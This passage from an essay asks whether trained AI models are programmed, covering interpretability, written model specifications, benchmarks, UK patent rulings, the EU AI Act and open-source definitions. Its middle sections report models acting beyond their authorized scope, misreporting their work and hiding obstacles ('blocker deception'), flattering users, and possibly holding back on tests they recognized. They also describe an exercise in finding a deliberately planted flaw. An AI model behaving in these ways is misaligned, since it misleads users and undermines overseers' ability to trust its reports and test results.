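Amodei had a reason to stress the mystery, because he was asking companies and governments to support a kind of research that Anthropic does. But few manufacturers volunteer that they don't understand their product, and I'd take him at his word. He overstates the contrast with ordinary software, which also does things nobody chose, such as the crash in Java's binary search. The gardening comparison leaves out how specifically developers can shape a model when they want to. Anthropic's researchers in effect wrote thousands of documents to give a model a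 false belief, and a gardener has no such control over a plant. People also wrote every step of the process by which a network "grows", which isn't true of a seed's biology.

The comparison is most accurate about whether anyone can explain why a system behaves as it does. The programmer who wrote the tipping feature can explain it, or a colleague can read the code, but nobody has ever had an explanation for most of what a language model does.

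### What interpretability can recover

Interpretability researchers have worked out the complete algorithms used by networks that only do modular addition. In large models, they have identified only parts of the computation. Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million interpretable signals, which they call features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Some features are quite subtle, such as one for hesitating or hedging. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

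Researchers can also turn a feature up to see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can sometimes follow a chain of features too. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a Claude model activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, and then one for Austin. Nobody could explain an answer this well a few years earlier. But tracing the chain took manual work, and researchers had found only a small number of such chains in a model that probably contains millions.

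Interpretability tools don't always beat simpler methods. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a basic method that looks for a single direction in the network's activity that indicates such a request. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists as an open question which changes in a model's behaviour reflect real changes in its internal mechanisms.

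Anthropic also ran an exercise in which one group deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and four other groups tried to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could examine its weights and training data. This is encouraging for anyone who fears sabotage, but behaviours that nobody planned may be harder to find, because searchers don't know that there is anything to look for.

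Even a perfect reading of the weights would leave Lovelace's question partly open. Researchers who recover a rule from a network have a theory in Raymond Turner's sense, because if the network departs from the rule, they correct the rule. The rule counts as something people ordered only if they had decided on it beforehand. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Such a scan could show what a network does without establishing that its developers had asked for it.

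### Orders in plain language

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents in ordinary English that describe how their models should behave. These documents are the closest thing to giving a model orders in words. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, ranks the instructions a model may receive, so that a user can't override a developer's restrictions and neither can override certain OpenAI rules. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The January 2026 version mostly gives reasons for the conduct it describes and adds a few absolute prohibitions.

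A model doesn't execute these documents as a processor executes code. Developers have to turn the text into training. In a method that OpenAI described in December 2024 under the name deliberative alignment, they do it like this:

1. They put the relevant policy into the prompt and have a model reason about a request and answer it.
2. Another model, which also has the policy in front of it, grades the answers.
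3. They keep the best answers and fine-tune on them with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model has to learn what the policy says.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model that can see the policy supplies the reward.

Anthropic has Claude use its current constitution to write training data and rank answers. The company's original method, from 2022, was broadly similar. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a written principle, and later compared pairs of answers to decide which followed the principle better.

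One neural network generates the training examples, another scores them against a written policy, and a third learns from the results. If the scoring network misinterprets a sentence in the policy, the reward will be wrong even though the sentence was right. People have proved some compilers correct using formal definitions of programming languages, but no such definition exists for proving that a policy has been translated correctly into rewards.

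The documents are still specifications, because when a model departs from one, its developers normally keep the document and retrain the model. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had begun flattering users. Its Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well on the company's standard tests. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release.

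This is one of the better cases for the view that training is programming. The engineers noticed that the model was breaking a written rule, traced the violation to a recent change and undid the change. But the change was to the reward as a whole, and they found it by comparing two versions of the model. Nobody had predicted from the new reward that the model would flatter people.

Outside researchers have measured compliance more widely. Ahmed Ahmed, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own documents and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, wrote over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as fairness to customers and a company's profit. On requests where OpenAI's models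 disagreed sharply with one another, they were far more likely to break the Model Spec. The language models used as graders often disagreed about whether an answer complied.

That disagreement suggests that some of the trouble comes from ambiguity in the text. English sentences leave some cases open, much as the two training examples left (1, 0) open, and a model that follows one reasonable reading hasn't violated the text. But the flattery didn't follow from a reasonable reading, and neither did the faults that OpenAI found in a later model.

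### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September, after its internal tests. Mint, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking the user for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

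OpenAI was applying an existing standard when it objected. The Model Spec already required agents to keep to an agreed scope, and *Path to Astra* had named respect for authorized scope as a focus of the previous model's training. The previous model followed this requirement well, by OpenAI's account, but the next model followed it less well.

Jain's explanation was that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. The two could be connected, since a model that learns to keep going will also keep going when it should have asked. In ordinary code, a programmer could raise the number of retries without changing the permission check. Developers who train for persistence can't be sure that nothing else will change, just as correcting one answer in the one-weight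 network changed the other.

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes passages from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. They say that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception", which is presumably about the same fault. OpenAI had identified the behaviour and begun to measure it, but released the model before fully removing it.

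The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves differently in tests, its scores are a less reliable guide to how it will behave for users. thezvi suspects that the new model held back on some biology tests because it recognized them as tests, though the evidence is indirect.

### Chollet and tasks the developers have not seen

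François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a system's high score on a task is little evidence of how well it copes with anything new. In his view, developers can raise the score by writing their own knowledge of the task into the code or by supplying practically unlimited training data, and either way the score reflects what they provided.

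The clinic's network illustrates the second way. If the doctor labels all 32 possible sets of answers, the network only has to store them and never has to generalize. She has specified each of its decisions as fully as if she had typed out a table. Samuel would have accepted this description, but it fits real tasks less well, because nobody can list every request that a language model might get.

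Chollet's remedy was to test a system on tasks that neither it nor its developers have met before. Holding back some examples isn't enough, because a developer who knows what kind of task is coming can build the solution in. Chollet also wanted to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. With the paper he published a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule to work out from a few examples.

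ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026 by the foundation he co-founded, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out by trying things what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on games that the foundation doesn't publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
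|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A harness is the ordinary code that passes the state of the game to the model and sends back its moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model decides to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

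OpenAI's staff hadn't foreseen how much the harness would matter. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), they recall being "puzzled" by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, given that it had solved open problems in mathematics. The scores tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations, so people had underestimated the model for months because of a few lines of code. Before launch, ARC Prize's staff expected AI systems to need many more moves than people do, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

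Probably no one "bought" this result in Chollet's sense, at least not game by game. OpenAI's developers can't have written out winning moves for games they had not seen, and Astra worked out the rules as it played, using a shorthand it made up for each game. But the developers knew the format, because ARC Prize publishes some of the games, and a company can train on anything that resembles them. We can't tell from the scores how much of this practice Astra had. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

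## How courts, regulators and software licences have answered

British judges have had to decide whether a trained network is a program, because the Patents Act 1977 bars patents on "a program for a computer" as such. Between 2022 and 2026, a patent office official and three courts ruled in a case about a network that recommends music. Only one of the four found that the network wasn't a program.

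### A network that recommends music

The applicant, Emotional Perception AI, wanted to patent a system that finds music tracks that feel alike, whatever their genre. The system is trained on pairs of tracks. A language-processing network converts people's written descriptions of each track, such as "sad" or "relaxing", into coordinates. The distance between a pair's coordinates measures how differently people describe the two tracks. A second network, the one being trained, gives each track another set of coordinates based on properties a machine can measure, such as speed and loudness.

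If two tracks are 1 unit apart by their descriptions and 4 units apart by their sound, the objective penalizes the mismatch, and the optimizer changes the weights so that the distance by sound shrinks towards 1. After training on many such pairs, the network can take a track that nobody has described and place it near tracks that people would describe in similar words.

Much like the engineer with the spring, the company had decided what the network should match but didn't know beforehand which combination of speed, loudness and timbre would do it.

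Phil Thorpe, the patent office's hearing officer, refused Emotional Perception AI's application in June 2022. The company had argued that a network built as a dedicated electronic circuit contains no program, and that the same network running as software should not be treated less favourably. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited* (2024), it also separated the choices people make, which define the problem and the training method, from the weights that training produces. Its expert, Professor Pardoe, said that training creates an internal model independent of the programmer. Thorpe did not accept that training was entirely independent of a programmer's instructions, since the programmer sets the boundaries within which the network learns.

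Thorpe's point is right but limited. The dinner host's five rules also set boundaries, but that alone doesn't show that she knew the guest list.

### The High Court in 2023

The company appealed, and Sir Anthony Mann reversed the decision in November 2023. He understood the patent office to have conceded that a network built as a circuit has no program, although the office later said he had misunderstood it. He agreed that training involves a program, because people write the training script, set the objective and choose the learning algorithm. But he thought the programming ended there, because a trained circuit works from what it has learned for itself rather than from instructions a human laid down in advance. He saw no reason to treat a software version of the same network differently, so he held that it wasn't a program either.

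Eight days later, the UK Intellectual Property Office published *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)* (2023). It told its examiners to immediately stop objecting to neural networks on the ground that they were programs.

Wolters Kluwer's *Emotionally Yours*, a commentary on the judgment, criticizes Mann for limiting programming to the steps in which a person gives a computer instructions. Learning runs automatically because someone deliberately programmed a computer to run it, and the commentary argues that producing a network rather than ordinary executable code doesn't change the nature of the activity.

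On Mann's view, origin decides whether a network is a program. This has the stranger consequence that a network whose weights someone set by hand is a program, but a trained network with identical weights isn't. His reasoning makes more sense as an answer to whether anyone specified what the network does, which does depend on history, as it did for the lottery organiser and her cousin.

### The Court of Appeal in 2024

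The patent office took the case to the Court of Appeal, where the company put Mann's view more fully. It said that a program is a series of logical "if-then" statements written by a human, who defines exactly what the computer does and so has to understand both the problem and its solution. Networks are useful because they handle problems that nobody knows how to solve in this way. The company granted that choosing the objective and the data may involve "enormous insight", but said that the computer scientist still doesn't know which patterns the network will pick up, and usually can't work out afterwards how it reaches its answers.

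Lord Justice Birss defined a computer as a machine that processes information, and a program as the set of instructions that makes it process information in a particular way. On these definitions, a network's weights are a program, because putting different weights into the network makes the same machine process information differently.

He then rejected the company's proposed limits one at a time:

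- On the human author, he pointed out that ordinary computers run machine code, which a compiler produces and people find hard to understand. He saw no basis in law for separating instructions made by a computer from instructions made by a person.
- On problems too hard for programmers, he said that ordinary computers also solve problems that people can't solve unaided.
- On learning, he held that "how the program came into being is irrelevant".
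- On permanence, he noted that the chips in payment cards and washing machines have programs that nobody can change, and people still distinguish the program from the chip.
- On the lack of "if-then" statements, he said it made no difference that the weights mostly work in parallel.

Birss had also explained that an engineer can copy the weights from a trained network into another with the same structure, which will then do the same job without training. This seems to be the best evidence for his conclusion, because people copy software from one machine to another in the same way. Mann's description doesn't fit the second network, because it learned nothing for itself.

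His use of compilers avoids the problem with the philosophical comparison, because he relied only on the fact that a program can lack a human author.

Some specialists still objected. A research summary published by Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2025) attributed the ruling to a misunderstanding of how networks work, on the grounds that networks aren't machines and weights aren't programs in themselves. The criticism has some force, because a list of two billion numbers does nothing until someone decides how to arrange them into layers and what to calculate with them.

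### The Supreme Court in 2026

On 11 February 2026 the UK Supreme Court addressed that problem in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) by defining the program more broadly. Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, held that a network is an abstract model, a series of mathematical operations that many kinds of hardware can carry out. In their view, the weights are only part of the program. According to SCC Online's *Inside Landmark UK Supreme Court Ruling*, the rest consists of the number of layers and neurons, the connections between them and the activation functions, which turn each neuron's total into its output.

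The justices also thought Birss's definition of a computer was too broad. According to NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court*, they said it would cover a smoke detector, a basic oven and a jukebox, all of which take in information and produce an output. But they rejected the company's narrower definition, under which a computer needs a central processor that executes instructions in sequence. That would have tied a treaty signed in 1973 to one technology and left out analogue and quantum computers. They described a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow "to produce desired manipulations of data".

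They agreed with Birss that it doesn't matter whether a person wrote the weights or training produced them, and added that it doesn't matter if nobody could have predicted them. According to the headnotes in IPPT's *Artifical Neural Networks are “programs for computers* (2026), once the law treats instructions made by a computer like instructions made by a person, the method used to program that computer can't matter. People who write a training script are therefore programming a computer to generate a program. As with Samuel's checkers program, that leaves open who, if anyone, chose the result.

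Nothing in the official summary depends on whether the company had decided where any particular song should go, although the word "desired" might suggest that somebody has to want each result. The company did want tracks that people would describe alike to end up close together, and it would have retrained a network that failed to do this, so it had a specification by Raymond Turner's test. The court didn't ask how much the specification covered.

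The company still won the appeal. For twenty years, British courts had asked what an invention adds to existing technology and whether that addition is technical. The Supreme Court replaced this test with the European Patent Office's, under which a claim avoids the exclusion for computer programs if it involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. A network needs hardware to run, and the company's claims also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device. The British patent office had therefore been wrong to refuse the application as a program "as such".

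### The refusal of October 2026

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the patent office to decide whether the invention was new and inventive. Before deciding that, the hearing officer had to filter out any features that did not contribute to the invention's technical character.

According to Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception And The Limits Of Technical Character At The UKIPO*, the company argued at the August 2026 hearing that training the network to bring the two kinds of distance into line was itself a technical contribution. This placed the invention in the objective that people had devised, whereas in the Court of Appeal the company had stressed how much the network works out for itself. The two positions are compatible, and the company had already acknowledged the insight behind the objective. But the change of emphasis suggests that the same people will describe training as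 programming or as discovery depending on what they need to prove.

The hearing officer refused the application again on 1 October. Uzbeck and Bell (2026) explain in *Emotional Perception* that he decided a file that a user finds emotionally closer to what she wanted is not a technical result, because the system doesn't find the file faster or with less computing power. He therefore disregarded the details of the training, which left a computer running a program that selects a file, and he found that obvious. If he had counted the result as technical, he would have found that the invention was not obvious. The company had until 29 October to appeal.

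After four years of litigation, British patent law treats a trained network as a program regardless of how its weights were set. No judge had to decide whether the company seeking the patent had specified the network's recommendations. The courts decided whether the finished network is a program, while Lovelace's objection depends mainly on what people knew and told the machine to do.

### The European Union's definition of AI

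European legislators made a distinction that the British judges had refused to make. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, defines AI systems in article 3 as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Under recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

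European legislators described inference as including the ability to derive models or algorithms from data. Samuel had used the word "derived" to argue that a machine adds nothing of its own. The legislators used almost the same idea to identify machines that need special rules, because a machine's makers may not easily foresee what it derives.

Because the recital includes the word "solely", it is compatible with the view that training involves human instruction. People choose a network's objective and architecture, so they define some of its rules but not all of them.

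The Act's definition of AI includes some hand-written systems and excludes some learned ones. Recital 12 counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gave the example of early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied and programmers encoded. The Commission excluded some systems that learn from data, such as one that always predicts the historical average price of a share. It also excluded established methods such as linear regression when people use them for well-understood optimization, reasoning that they don't go beyond basic data processing. The one-weight network that learned to double its input is a linear regression, so it would probably fall outside the Act even though its weight came from training.

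The Commission excluded a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula, because the program needs no prior learning from data. Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted its own scoring formula, would be harder to exclude on that ground.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Their treatment of regression is hard to defend in principle, since a regression and a network with billions of weights may use the same optimizer. The Commission seems to have wanted to keep spreadsheets and routine statistics out of a law about risky systems, and a test based purely on where the rules came from would not have done that.

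The Commission's account of objectives is more convincing. The Act covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". According to the guidelines, explicit objectives are those that developers encode directly, such as a cost function to minimize. Implicit objectives can be inferred from the system's behaviour and may arise from its training data. Under this description, the CoinRun agent had an explicit objective of reaching the coin and, arguably, an implicit one of going right.

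The Act applies to the makers of a system even if they never wrote the rules it follows. Suppliers of a high-risk system must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, test the system, and record their main design choices, including what they designed it to optimize for. Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a learning machine's behaviour, and the Act partly addresses this by holding suppliers responsible for their own decisions in training and testing it.

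### What counts as a model's source code

Licence writers have faced a narrower version of the question. Version 2 of the GNU General Public License, published by the Free Software Foundation in 1991, requires those who distribute a program to make its source code available. It defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, adopted a similar test and excluded intermediate forms such as the output of a translator.

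The test is easy to apply to a program written in C. Programmers change the program by editing the C, so handing over only the machine code fails the test. For a trained model, the test has two plausible answers, because people can change the model by training its weights further or by changing the data and retraining.

The two-weight network shows what someone loses without the data. Suppose its developer hands over only the weights from one of the runs, a = 2.5 and b = −0.5, and the recipient wants the output for (1, 0) to be 1. If she trains on that example alone, a falls to 1 and b stays at −0.5, because b has no effect when the second input is 0. The output for (1, 1), which was correctly 2, is now 0.5. If she also had the two original examples, she could train on all three and keep the other answers correct.

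Larger models can usually take some new training without losing so much of what they have already learned. In a February 2025 statement, the software company Red Hat argued that most improvements to models don't involve the original data, because people adjust the weights or fine-tune. It proposed openly licensed weights, together with open-source software, as the minimum for open-source AI. Red Hat fairly describes what most users do, but most users can't afford to repeat pretraining and rarely have the data, so their habits don't show which form of a model they would prefer to work from if they had the choice.

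### The Open Source AI Definition and its critics

The Open Source Initiative published its answer, the Open Source AI Definition, in October 2024. For a system to qualify as open source, its developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". That information includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labeled and filtered them, and where others can get any data that are public or for sale. The developer doesn't have to release data that can't lawfully or properly be shared, such as medical records.

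In the two-weight case, such a description could replace the data completely, because anyone told that the inputs were equal pairs and the right answer was their sum could write equally good examples. For a language model, a description leaves more out. Nobody could have reconstructed the effect of Cloud's number lists from a statement that they contained filtered lists of numbers. Someone who builds a "substantially equivalent" model may also get different behaviour on unusual inputs, as happened with the 100 copies of BERT. That could happen even if the original developer released every document, which is a good reason for the definition to require the weights as well.

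During the drafting, the Initiative reported that models such as EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo would probably meet its requirements, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral would not. Many models whose weights are released without much information about their data fail this test, and people increasingly call them "open-weight".

Critics from the free software movement thought the definition required too little. In October 2024, the Free Software Foundation announced that it was working on its own criteria. It said it couldn't call a machine-learning application free unless all the training data and the scripts that process them gave users the same freedoms to run, study, change and share that it demands of software. The Foundation accepted that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical data, but it would still call the application nonfree,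 even if using it to help diagnose disease might be excusable.

This position separates two questions that the Open Source AI Definition combines: whether a developer is right to withhold the data, and whether users can fully study and change the model without them. The Foundation has the better argument here, because a good reason for keeping the records private doesn't give anyone else the means to find out what the model learned from them. The Initiative's best reply is practical, that a stricter definition would exclude useful medical models however much else their developers shared.

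Developers of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, expect to be able to build the software they distribute from source. One of them, Mo Zhou, drafted an informal policy that used the term "toxic candy" for freely licensed models trained on unfree or unavailable data. In April 2025 he then proposed a formal resolution that models released without their training data do not meet Debian's guidelines for free software, but he withdrew it in May, before a vote.

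Releasing a model's training data lets users search for possible sources of its output, which they can't do with the weights alone. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI introduced OLMoTrace, which searches the full training data of its OLMo models for passages that match a model's output word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the output.

The AI Act exempts makers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Makers who qualify must still publish a summary of the training data, but not the data themselves.

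### Why the answers differ

Each body used the word for its own purpose, and another body's definition would have worked poorly for it. If the British courts had adopted the distinction in the AI Act's recital 12, they would have faced the same problem as Mann, with two identical networks, only one of which is a program. If the European legislators had adopted the Supreme Court's definition of a program, the AI Act would cover every payment card. A judge's ruling that the weights are a program doesn't help a licence writer, because compiled machine code is also a program and nobody accepts it as source code.

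| Who answered | What they had to decide | What mattered to them |
|---|---|---|
| UK Supreme Court | Whether the patent exclusion for programs covers a network | What the finished system makes a computer do |
| EU legislators | Which systems need special rules | Whether people alone defined the rules |
| Open Source Initiative | What developers must share | Whether others can use, study and rebuild the system |
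| Free Software Foundation | Whether users are free | Whether users have everything, including the data |

The origin of a network's weights may eventually matter in court because of copyright. CMS's *Patentability of AI inventions*, a law firm's comment on the High Court ruling, says that a primary reason for excluding programs from patents is to avoid overlap with copyright. But copyright requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and the firm thought a developer might struggle to show this for a network's weights. If so, a network could be excluded from patents as a program without getting the copyright protection that helped to justify the exclusion.

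British law has had a possible way round this since 1988, when Parliament provided for works that a computer generates without a human author. The legal author of such a work is the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Whether this covers weights is uncertain, but it describes what developers do more closely than any patent ruling does. Developers arrange the training, and the law could give them rights in the weights without a finding that they wrote them.
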